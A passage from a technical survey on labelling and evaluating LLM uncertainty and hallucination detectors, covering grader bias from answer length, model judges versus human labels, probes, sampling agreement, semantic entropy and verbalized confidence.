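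| Detector | Perfect grading | Four random errors | Four errors, all on long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ignores length | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fair, ignores length | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Length alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Both cases have the same number of grading mistakes, but in the second a worthless detector scores best. More test questions would not help, because the bias does not average out. By the same arithmetic, a detector that called short answers uncertain would fall to 0.26.

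Length is the easiest such factor to measure. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words are another, because such words might raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference.

### Two probes with different labels

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by changing only the grader and keeping the answers and detectors fixed. They used seven kinds of grader, some at several thresholds, with four question-answering datasets, four models of about 7 billion parameters and eight detection methods. They also had four people grade each of 450 answers from one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B.

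They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The human graders agreed with each other at 0.83 to 0.86. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge agreed with them at 0.80 to 0.85, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts, agreed with them at 0.82 to 0.87. ROUGE-L F1 agreed with them at 0.45 to 0.47 with a threshold of 0.1, and at exactly 0 with a threshold of 0.5, the threshold used in four earlier papers.

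The zero arises partly because the prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which can hardly score 0.5 against a two-word reference answer. But no threshold was reliable on every dataset. Grading at 0.1 matched human judgments much better than grading at 0.3 on TriviaQA, and the reverse was true on SimpleQA.

The ranking of detectors changed with the grader. Answer length alone was a competitive detector under word-overlap and embedding graders, but it came last under the model judges. The ranks of perplexity (a score based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens), whole-answer probability and the probes also changed a lot. Whole-answer probability is an obvious candidate for length bias, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*, an earlier paper from the same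 project, traced the conflicting conclusions of two research groups to this link between grader, detector and length.

The experiment included two probes. Both were logistic regressions on the hidden state of the answer's last token, and they differed only in their training labels, which came from ROUGE-L for one and from the Qwen judge for the other. Their rank correlations were:

| Probe | With answer length | With ROUGE-L labels (F1 above 0.5) | With judge labels |
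|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ROUGE-L labels | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Trained on judge labels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The two probes' correlation was only 0.1. The first had mostly learned to predict length, which a hidden state evidently encodes well. Scored against ROUGE-L, it would look like a working uncertainty detector, and its training and test results would not reveal the problem. A probe is more likely than perplexity to pick up the grader's bias because training fits the probe to that bias, whereas perplexity would share it only by coincidence.

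A simple control is to compare only answers of similar length. *Grounding Probes* (2026) applied it to a probe that detects claims unsupported by a source text. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664. Restricting comparisons to answers in the same tenth of the length distribution lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explained little of that probe's success.

### Regrading existing detectors

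In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated six detectors that need no labelled training data. They graded answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three datasets, first with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and then with GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

Janiak and colleagues first checked ROUGE and the judge on 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, with three people labelling each answer. Both graders rejected 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong. But only 40.1% of the answers that ROUGE rejected were wrong according to the human labels, compared with 73.6% for the judge. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these figures don't estimate either grader's precision on ordinary answers. They do show that when the two disagreed, the judge usually agreed with the human labels.

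On the same model and dataset, the AUROCs changed as follows:

| Detector | Graded by ROUGE-L | Graded by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank (how many dimensions the hidden states fill) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore (how much hidden states vary across samples) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
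| LogDet (spread of hidden states in one answer) | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy rose from fourth place to first, and perplexity fell from third to fifth. Perplexity's score dropped by about 31% from its starting value. The paper's headline figure is 45.9% because it divides the drop by the lower score instead.

Random grading errors can't explain these drops, because they pull a detector's measured performance toward 0.5. If ROUGE's errors were random, the detectors should have looked worse under ROUGE than under the judge. All six looked better, which implies that ROUGE's errors were correlated with the detectors' scores. On TriviaQA answers from Llama, perplexity instead improved from 0.733 under ROUGE to 0.789 under the judge, as we'd expect if ROUGE's errors there were closer to random.

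Answer length is again the likely explanation. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times. This added no information, but it raised the AUROC measured with ROUGE on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964. Showing the model five example answers reduced the gap between graders in most cases, probably because the model then wrote short answers like those in the answer key.

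Unlike Santilli and colleagues, Janiak and colleagues found that, with example answers in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers remained a good detector even when the judge graded the answers. For Mistral, its mean AUROC was 0.71, against 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers may be longer because a model that lacks the fact tends to hedge and elaborate. Janiak and colleagues also counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer, which may explain part of length's success. Removing all effects of length from a detector could therefore discard real information. It is safer to report length as a baseline and measure how much a detector adds to it.

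### Good judges can still rank detectors badly

Both groups recommend model judges, and strong evidence shows that these judges grade answers better than word overlap does. But a highly accurate judge may still rank detectors incorrectly. Ilia and Aziz tested this by having people grade answers from four models to 300 trivia questions, 100 for each combination of model and question type. They ranked seven detectors by AUROC, first against the human labels and then against each automated grader's labels.

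The best detectors lost the most AUROC to grading errors. On TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 against human labels. Under graders with an F1 above 0.7, it lost 0.11 on average, while the weakest of the seven detectors, which started at 0.69, lost 0.07. Some of this is the shrinkage described above, which is largest for scores furthest from 0.5. But shrinkage cannot raise a score, and under the worst graders the AUROC for the entropy of Qwen 7B's sampled answers rose from 0.67, the lowest of the seven, to an average of 0.96.

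Even graders with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 differed considerably in how well they reproduced the human ranking of detectors. F1 does not show whether a grader tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones, or how confident each detector was about the misgraded answers. On the Llama answers, GPT-5.4-mini and ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 had similar F1 scores, but GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes seemed to lower the score of whole-answer probability more, while ROUGE-L's seemed to lower the score of verbalized confidence more.

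In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found the same thing among models that judge whether a document supports a claim. GPT-4-turbo and a 7-billion-parameter judge had almost equal balanced accuracy, 76.2% and 77.4%. But on 5 of 14 datasets, both judges flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. The judges also tended to accept unsupported claims that copied the document's wording and reject supported ones that paraphrased it. If a detector's scores also depended on copying, these errors would bias its evaluation, as length does when ROUGE is the grader.

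### When judge and detector share a model

The main objection to model judges is that many detectors use language models too. If a judge and a detector share a misconception, the judge will accept a false answer, the detector will rate it as certain, and that rating will be counted as correct. Santilli and colleagues acknowledge that using one model in both roles could inflate a detector's score, though they expect the effect to be modest because good judges rarely err.

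Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues measured a case in which the effect was large. Their benchmark asks whether answers are faithful to retrieved documents, and it has both human labels and labels from a commercial language model. The F1 scores of four detectors were:

| Detector | Against model-made labels | Against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude judge with three examples in its prompt | 0.929 | 0.692 |
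| Claude judge with an optimized prompt | 0.912 | 0.670 |
| Consistency of Claude's sampled answers | 0.763 | 0.675 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.708 | 0.663 |

The four detectors are nearly tied when scored against human labels, but the Claude judges lead by a wide margin when scored against the model-made labels. Those labels were 74.9% accurate, exactly the accuracy of the plain Claude judge in the same tests, and they probably came from that judge or something very like it. If so, this is close to the worst case, because the labels mostly measure whether a detector agrees with Claude.

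Probes can learn the bias from their training labels. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) used labels from a Mistral-7B judge and acknowledges that they may carry that model's bias. A test set graded by the same judge would not expose the problem, and the same is true of the web-search labels of Obeso and colleagues. *Grounding Probes* acknowledges this problem with its human labels, since the same annotation rules governed its training and test data.

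Choosing a judge from another company has limited benefit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately under several judges and prompts and averaging the results. Using four judges cuts the spread of the estimate by about half. Averaging also makes it harder to pick a grader that favors a particular detector. By choosing the grader to suit perplexity, Ielanskyi and colleagues raised the share of tests in which perplexity placed in the top three from 12.5% to 44.4%. But averaging does not remove errors that the judges have in common.

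### Checking the judge against people

The best reply to the objection is to have people grade a sample. *HALP* (2026), a study of probes on models that read images, shows that this can take little labelling. Three experts labelled 200 examples, and the GPT-4 judge matched their consensus on 97% of them. Ilia and Aziz found that around 100 answers per setting were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. They add that the check should also cover the ranking, by scoring the detectors on the hand-labelled sample with the human labels and again with the automatic grader's, to see whether the order stays the same. With so few answers, only large differences between detectors will be clear.

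Validating a grader on other data is a poor substitute for validating it on the data at hand. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the mix of accepted and rejected examples in a judge's prompt can inflate the accuracy the judge reports, and recommends human validation for each new kind of data. Statistical correction can also mislead. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied methods that estimate a judge's error rates and adjust for them when comparing models. If the judge is more reliable on one model than on another, a shared adjustment can reverse the comparison while appearing precise. Solving the shrinkage formula for the true AUROC carries a similar risk, because it requires grading errors to be independent of the detector's score, which is the assumption most in doubt.

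Human labels also contain errors. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues had annotators check answers against long documents. Individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six labels for each item. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge. If the reference is wrong, annotators who follow those instructions carefully will all give the wrong label.

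## Sampling agreement and semantic entropy as labels

Sampling agreement and semantic entropy compare a model's answers only with one another, so researchers can compute both without an answer key. They still need software to identify differently worded answers that mean the same thing, and its errors affect the label just as a grader's errors do.

### Sampling agreement

To compute sampling agreement, a researcher asks a model the same question $K$ times with sampling on, groups the matching answers, and divides the size of the largest group, $n_{\max}$, by $K$:

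$$C(x)=\frac{n_{\max}}{K}.$$

Many papers call sampling agreement "self-consistency." In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) distinguishes it from the share of samples that are right (empirical accuracy) and from whether the most common answer is right. In the Australia example, where the model said Sydney eight times in ten, sampling agreement is 0.8, empirical accuracy is 0.2, and the most common answer is wrong.

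The lowest possible agreement depends on how many answers the question allows. As Ding notes, agreement on a four-option question stays near a quarter or above even if the model picks at random. With ten samples, at least three must fall on the same option, so agreement can't go below 0.3. On an open question, all ten answers can differ, which gives an agreement of 0.1. An agreement of 0.4 is therefore close to what guessing would produce on the four-option question, but it shows a clear preference on the open one.

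A variant measures agreement with one particular answer. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) computes the fraction of answers that match a main answer, counting the main answer itself. With the same ten samples as before, the result is 9/11 (0.82) if the main answer is Sydney and 3/11 (0.27) if it is Canberra. Unlike $C(x)$, this variant can give different labels to two answers to the same question.

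Even two samples per question can be useful if there are enough questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fixes one sampled answer, draws another, and records a 1 if they match and a 0 if they don't. The average over draws is the share of samples that would match the fixed answer. Pooling these results over many questions is enough to calibrate a confidence score. A probe could learn from them too, but one that read only the question would learn the probability that two random answers match, which is different from $C(x)$. For the Australia question, that probability is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68.

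### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy takes every group into account. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it in 2024. The revised method samples ten answers at temperature 1, drawing each token from the 50 most probable, narrowed to the smallest set that holds at least 90% of the probability.

The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, so that neither can be true without the other. Entailment is judged in the context of the question. "Sydney" on its own implies nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" it implies "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the reverse also holds. Either a small model trained to recognize entailment or a general language model with a suitable prompt can do this check.

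The grouping algorithm compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group, adds it to a group if entailment holds in both directions, and otherwise starts a new group. Using only the first member saves comparisons, but it works reliably only if A means the same as C whenever A means the same as B and B the same as C. An imperfect entailment model can give judgments that don't meet this condition, and then the groups depend on the order of the answers.

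The probability of a group $c$ is the total probability of all the texts in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these group probabilities:

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\ln P(c\mid x).$$

Nobody can list every text a model might write, so researchers estimate the sum from the samples. In their main version, Farquhar and colleagues start with the log-probability the model gives each sampled answer and average it over the answer's tokens, because a long answer would otherwise get a tiny probability. They concede that this averaging has "little theoretical justification". They then add up the resulting probabilities in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1.

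The discrete version ignores token probabilities and uses the share of answers in each group, $n_c/K$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}(x)=-\sum_{c}\frac{n_c}{K}\ln\frac{n_c}{K}.$$

For the Australia question this is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats. The discrete version needs only the text of the answers, so it works for models that don't expose their probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the main version, and Kossen and colleagues used it to label the training data for their probes.

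Two papers can use the name "semantic entropy" for different calculations. The 2023 estimator averaged $-\ln P(c\mid x)$ over the groups with equal weight. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that equal weighting would be correct only if the groups were drawn in proportion to their probability. For two groups with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, equal weighting gives 0.92 nats, while weighting by probability gives 0.50.

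### How the two labels differ

Agreement depends only on the largest group, while entropy depends on how the remaining answers are spread as well. The table shows some ways in which ten answers can divide:

| Shares of the ten answers | Sampling agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
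| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 and five shares of 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.50 |

Sampling agreement and semantic entropy can rank two questions in opposite orders. A model that gives one answer seven times in ten samples and three other answers once each has higher agreement than one that splits six to four between two answers, but it also has higher entropy. With ten samples, an agreement of 0.8 limits entropy to 0.50 or 0.64, so the choice of label matters little. At an agreement of 0.5, entropy can range from 0.69 to 1.50.

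Agreement seems the more natural label for someone who will act on the most common answer, since how the other answers are divided doesn't matter to them. Entropy is better for finding out whether the model has narrowed the possibilities at all.

### What the settings change

**Grouping.** Suppose five of the eight Sydney answers say "Sydney" and three say "Sydney, in New South Wales". The longer answer implies the shorter one, but a strict entailment model may not classify the shorter one as implying the longer. If so, the group of 0.8 splits into 0.5 and 0.3. Agreement falls to 0.5, and entropy rises to 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats, about twice the original value, although the language model's answers have not changed.

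Farquhar and colleagues report a case of this in which Llama 2, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The grouping step separated the year from the full date, so the method wrongly flagged the answer as arbitrary. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 for this step after finding that its entailment judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

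Other researchers group answers differently. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, extract a short answer from each response and group two answers only if the entailment probability is above 0.5 in both directions. *SEReDeEP* (2025) groups two answers only if DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both find two-way entailment, a stricter rule that will tend to produce more groups and higher entropy. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) works across languages, so it turns answers into vectors and groups those with a cosine similarity above 0.75.

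*Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) computes the entropy of the first word of 20 answers. This takes little compute and may be adequate for one-word answers, but it would treat "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Canberra" as the same answer, and "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" as different ones.

**The number of samples.** Entropy estimated from a few samples is too low on average, because rare meanings often don't appear. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the shortfall for large samples as about $(r-1)/2n$ nats, where $r$ is the number of possible meanings and $n$ is the number of samples. With ten samples, that is 0.05 nats for two possible meanings and 0.20 for five. The label therefore underestimates entropy most on questions where the model's answers are most scattered.

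In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared semantic entropy estimates from ten samples with values from 100 samples, which they treated as the truth. On the biomedical benchmark BioASQ, the mean squared error of discrete semantic entropy was between 1.64 and 2.04 for five models, or a typical error of 1.3 to 1.4 nats. The maximum possible value with ten samples is 2.30 nats.

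Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. A standard correction, which *SENECA* (2026) describes, starts with the share of samples that occur only once, which estimates the probability that the next sample will be something new. If ten answers split 7, 1, 1 and 1, the estimate is 0.3, and the corrected entropy is 1.43 nats instead of 0.94. In the Sydney and Canberra example, where each answer occurs more than once, the correction raises the entropy only from 0.50 to 0.54. McCabe and colleagues combined this approach with a second estimate of the number of meanings and reduced the error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83.

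The label can also change by chance from one set of samples to another. If a model answers "Sydney" with probability 0.8 and gives one other answer with probability 0.2, ten samples will contain at least nine Sydneys in about 38% of runs, and the entropy will be 0.33 or 0. If the cutoff between low and high entropy is 0.4, the question would be labeled "low" in those runs and "high" in nearly all the others.

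Pishehvar and colleagues divide entropy by $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of samples, to make results from different numbers of samples comparable. This puts every result on a scale from 0 to 1, but the same shares can still give different values when $K$ changes. Shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.31 with five samples, 0.22 with ten and 0.17 with twenty.

When a model chooses between two one-token answers, sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. *The Confidence Manifold* used a temperature of 0.7, which turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 into 0.88 and 0.12 and lowers entropy from 0.50 to 0.37 nats. Restricting which tokens can be sampled can also lower entropy. If the model gives Sydney 92% and Canberra 8%, a rule that keeps only the top 90% of the probability removes Canberra, and entropy drops from 0.28 nats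 to zero.

Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details, while Chen and colleagues warn that results often fall to chance level as the temperature approaches zero. Both can be right because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which can stay the same when all of them shrink but is lost when nearly all of them become zero. A "high" or "low" label changes more easily because it depends on where each value falls relative to a fixed threshold.

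### Where to cut between high and low

The usual probe needs a yes-or-no label, so someone has to turn entropy into two classes. Kossen and colleagues choose the cut that makes the values within each class as similar as possible. With $H_j$ for the entropy of question $j$, they minimize

$$\sum_{H_j\le\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{H_j>\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2$$

over all possible cuts $\gamma$, where the barred terms are the averages of the two classes. A simpler rule cuts at the median, so that half of the questions count as high and half as low.

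The two rules can label the Australia question differently. Suppose a small dataset has entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.50, 1.50 and 1.75, and Australia's is 0.50. The median falls between 0.33 and 0.50, so splitting there labels Australia high and gives a sum of squares of 0.95. Splitting between 0.50 and 1.50 labels it low and gives the lowest possible sum, 0.22.

With either rule, the label depends on the other questions in the dataset. Adding easy questions lowers the median, so a question's label can change from low to high even if the model's answers to it stay the same. If more than half of the questions have an entropy of zero, the median is zero, and "high" means only that the ten answers were not unanimous.

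Kossen and colleagues compared their cut with an even split for Llama-2-70B and found similar performance, with their cut slightly ahead. The two probes could still flag different questions, because questions with entropy between the two cuts get opposite training labels. For long answers, Kossen and colleagues also removed training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy, which improved performance slightly. This filtering is safer than that of Obeso and colleagues, described earlier, because it leaves the unclear cases in the test set.

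### The case for a label inside the model

Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy is a better training target than correctness because it is "an inherent property of the model". A hidden state should then contain the information needed to predict it. Correctness also depends on the world and on the answer key.

Semantic entropy also gives a sensible result for the model that guesses at composite numbers. The model is usually right by luck, but ten of its answers would vary so much that their entropy would be close to the maximum.

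Because the label needs no answer key, researchers could train a probe on any collection of questions, including ones that nobody has answered. The drawback is the computation needed to sample about ten answers to each training question and group them, though the trained probe does not require either step.

Their results give the argument some support. The probes identified high-entropy questions with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer, and did only slightly worse when they were given the hidden state from before the model began to answer. On the same data, entropy was easier to predict than correctness. That doesn't show whether probes for entropy or probes for correctness are better at catching wrong answers.

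Kossen and colleagues also tested whether a probe responds to changes in the model's uncertainty. They took trivia questions and added a passage containing the answer. Llama-2-7B's average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats, and the probe's predicted probability of high entropy fell too, although its training data contained no such passages. This is good evidence that the probe learned more than which questions are hard, because the questions stayed the same. An irrelevant passage of the same length would be a useful control, since a longer prompt alone might lower the probe's output.

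The label depends on the temperature, the number of samples, the model used to group the answers and the cutoff, so it is not a property of the language model alone.

### Yes-or-no questions

A probe can predict a label well by detecting something other than uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues found that probes on Llama-2-7B did very well on BioASQ even at early layers, where the model has done little processing. BioASQ was the only one of their four datasets with many yes-or-no questions. These questions have two likely meanings for an answer, so their entropy can't be much higher than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Kossen and colleagues concluded that a probe could get a high AUROC by recognizing the question type.

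If the entropy threshold is above 0.69, a model that answers "yes" five times and "no" five times gets the label "low", even though its answers are no better than coin tosses. The number of possible answers also affects sampling agreement. In Ding's tests, GPT-4.1 had an average agreement of 0.89 on four-option science questions and 0.46 on competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. These figures are hard to compare because the competition problems allow far more answers, though they may also have been harder for the model.

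Dividing entropy by the logarithm of the number of options helps when that number is known, because an even split between yes and no then scores 1. Open questions have no fixed number of options, so training and testing within one format is safer. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* divides a single dataset, PopQA, into questions with high and low entropy so that a difference between datasets cannot be mistaken for a difference in uncertainty.

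Question difficulty is another possible shortcut, besides format. Pishehvar and colleagues used semantic entropy to predict which questions a small model would get wrong. On synthetic arithmetic problems, a rule based only on the number of digits and operations did as well as entropy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 and clearly outperformed a measure of difficulty. Without the comparison with difficulty, both results would have looked like evidence that entropy captures something specific to the model. Questions with several right answers are a separate problem, because they raise entropy even when the model knows all the answers.

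### A model that always declines

If a model replies "I don't know" ten times, all ten replies fall into one group, so agreement is 1 and entropy is 0. The values would be the same if the model had stated a well-known fact ten times.

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had another model rate how much doubt Llama 3.1 expressed in its answers to trivia questions. When Llama consistently declined to answer, the expressed doubt was high and the semantic entropy was low. They call the low value an artifact of using entropy as a proxy for uncertainty. They do not consider the mismatch a problem, because the model "knows that it does not know" and responds appropriately.

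That is reasonable for their purpose of finding confident false answers. In a probe's training data, however, the artifact gives the same label to the questions a model knows best and those it most clearly does not know. The probe may then learn to predict whether the model will behave consistently, which would mislead a user who takes its output as a measure of knowledge. When the model refuses in only some samples, the refusals raise the entropy instead. Five refusals and five answers of "Sydney" have an entropy of 0.69 nats, although the model has named only one city.

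Llama 3.1 declined to answer 5% of questions on TriviaQA, 9% on NQ-Open and 43% on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things. The correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA. Refusals probably explain part of the difference.

A researcher can remove refusals before computing entropy, but this leaves no label for questions the model always declines. Prompting the model to guess produces a label for every question, but those labels describe behavior that users don't normally see. For most purposes, treating refusal as a third class alongside high and low entropy is probably better.

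### A model that repeats a false belief

The Australia question shows the most serious limitation. The model usually gives the same wrong answer, so agreement is high and entropy is low. More samples do not help. If the model answers Sydney 80% of the time, Sydney will be the absolute majority of ten answers about 97% of the time, and of fifty answers almost always. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) states that, in general, voting reduces the random variation between samples but cannot reveal a systematic error. Only labelled data can show that the most common answer is wrong.

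On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* measured an average semantic entropy of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The wrong answers were slightly less consistent, but both averages are close to zero, and the values for right and wrong answers overlap heavily.

Hidden states can contain information about such errors that the entropy label does not. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson et al., 2026) found that many of Qwen3-4B's answers to trivia questions, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero. A probe trained on correctness gave these answers a range of scores, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. These questions would give a probe trained on entropy no signal for learning that distinction, because their labels were all the same.

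### Whether it is all just clustering

In their 2026 position paper, Chen and colleagues raise this limitation as an objection to mainstream uncertainty methods, which they argue are "just unsupervised clustering algorithms". These methods group a model's outputs and measure how strongly one group dominates, which shows whether the outputs are consistent but not whether they are true.

Semantic entropy fits this description. Chen and colleagues extend the same description to methods that link similar answers in a graph and estimate the number of distinct meanings from the links. They also extend it to P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, because hidden states with high and low P(True) formed separate clusters in Qwen2.5-32B. The extension to P(True) is unconvincing because the model computes P(True) from a hidden state, so the states that lead to high and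 low values have to differ somehow.

They also object that clustering results depend on settings that nothing outside the method can justify. As evidence, they compared the tenth of questions that each method rated most uncertain on QASC, a science benchmark. Semantic entropy shared about 24% of these questions with the graph method and about 15% with P(True). Two random lists would share 10%. Methods that disagree this much can't all be measuring the same uncertainty well.

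Farquhar and colleagues have a good answer to the charge that semantic entropy ignores truth, since they meant it to detect arbitrary errors, not consistent ones. Their test sets contain both kinds, so they regard their AUROC scores as a lower bound on how well it detects arbitrary errors. Calling the method clustering describes how it works but doesn't show that it fails at this narrower task.

The label can also be checked. If a model says "Sydney" eight times in ten at temperature 1, anyone with the same model and settings can repeat the measurement. People can inspect how the answers were grouped by meaning, as Farquhar and colleagues had raters do for entailment, and can test the estimate against a larger sample, as McCabe and colleagues showed. No comparable check exists for how uncertain a model ought to be. Semantic entropy can therefore be defended as ground truth for whether a model's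 answers vary in meaning, but not for whether they are true.

Consistency is also useful in practice. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, maths and programming with five models. Two methods that measure similarity among sampled answers did best overall, though results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Chen and colleagues had already argued that such averages are dominated by easy cases and hide the confident errors that do the most harm.

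That reply may become stronger as models improve. Ou and colleagues found that larger models had lower uncertainty scores on every method they could compare. In Ding's tests on hard science questions, GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (0.89 against 0.82), but its most common answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). If consistency keeps growing faster than accuracy, these labels will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

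The complaint about settings is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues propose that researchers report a detector's performance over a range of settings instead of only at the best one. Researchers could do the same for training labels by computing semantic entropy at several temperatures and with two grouping models, then reporting how many questions switch between high and low entropy. A probe's errors on those questions may be due more to the label than to the probe.

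## Verbalized confidence as the label

The remaining candidate label is the model's stated confidence, the only one users can see. In the Australia example, the model states 95% confidence in "Sydney". Recording that figure takes one extra prompt and needs no answer key, repeated sampling or grouping by meaning. However, researchers collect stated confidence in several forms, which measure slightly different things.

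### Numbers, categories and hedges

The most direct method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed a model a question and its own earlier answer, then asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Dividing that number by 100 gives the label.

In their main experiments, they had the model choose one of ten phrases instead, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt gave each phrase a probability range, and the researchers used the midpoint as the label. "Highly likely" covered 0.8 to 0.9, so its label was 0.85. Each phrase began with a different token, so they could read the model's choice from a single next-token distribution. This method limits the labels' resolution, and no label can be higher than 0.95 or lower than 0.05.

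A hedge such as "Sydney, I think" contains no number at all. In their 2025 work on expressed doubt, Ji and colleagues define its uncertainty by its effect on a listener:

$$\mathrm{VU}(U\mid C)=1-\Pr(P\mid U,C),$$

where $P$ is the claim, $U$ is the wording and $C$ is the question. "Hmm, maybe Sydney" is more uncertain than "Sydney" because someone who hears it would give the claim a lower probability. In practice, another language model plays the listener and rates each answer. Ji and colleagues averaged the ratings over several sampled answers, so their label describes the question, and the answers behind it may name different cities.

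The rating model also needs to be checked against human judgments. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, added hedges to 300 short answers and compared a model's ratings with how decisive people had found the same hedges. The correlation was 0.67 with their chosen model and prompt, but only 0.21 with the scoring method of an earlier study. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 for short answers with a newer rating model. Even a rating that matches the human average can hide disagreement among readers, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents a hedge as a distribution of perceived confidence.

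### Predicting what the model will say

A probe trained on stated confidence learns to predict the statement. For the Australia question, the target is 0.95, so a probe that outputs 0.95 has no error, even though "Sydney" is wrong and two of the samples were "Canberra".

A numerical label has the advantage that it can't be misgraded, because the label is whatever number the model wrote, such as "95". But anyone can get that number by asking the model, so a probe that predicts it offers little beyond speed. A probe is more useful for predicting hedging, where the alternative is to sample several answers and have another model rate them.

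Stated confidence may also be a good label for whether a model will later commit to an answer or abstain. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes research in which stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A developer who wants to forecast abstention could reasonably train on it.

### A single direction for expressed doubt

Ji and colleagues looked for expressed doubt in the hidden states of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked trivia questions by how much doubt the answers expressed and took the questions at the two ends of the ranking. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states at the last token of the question within each group and subtracted one average from the other:

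$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{uncertain}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{certain}}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{uncertain}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{certain}}\rVert}.$$

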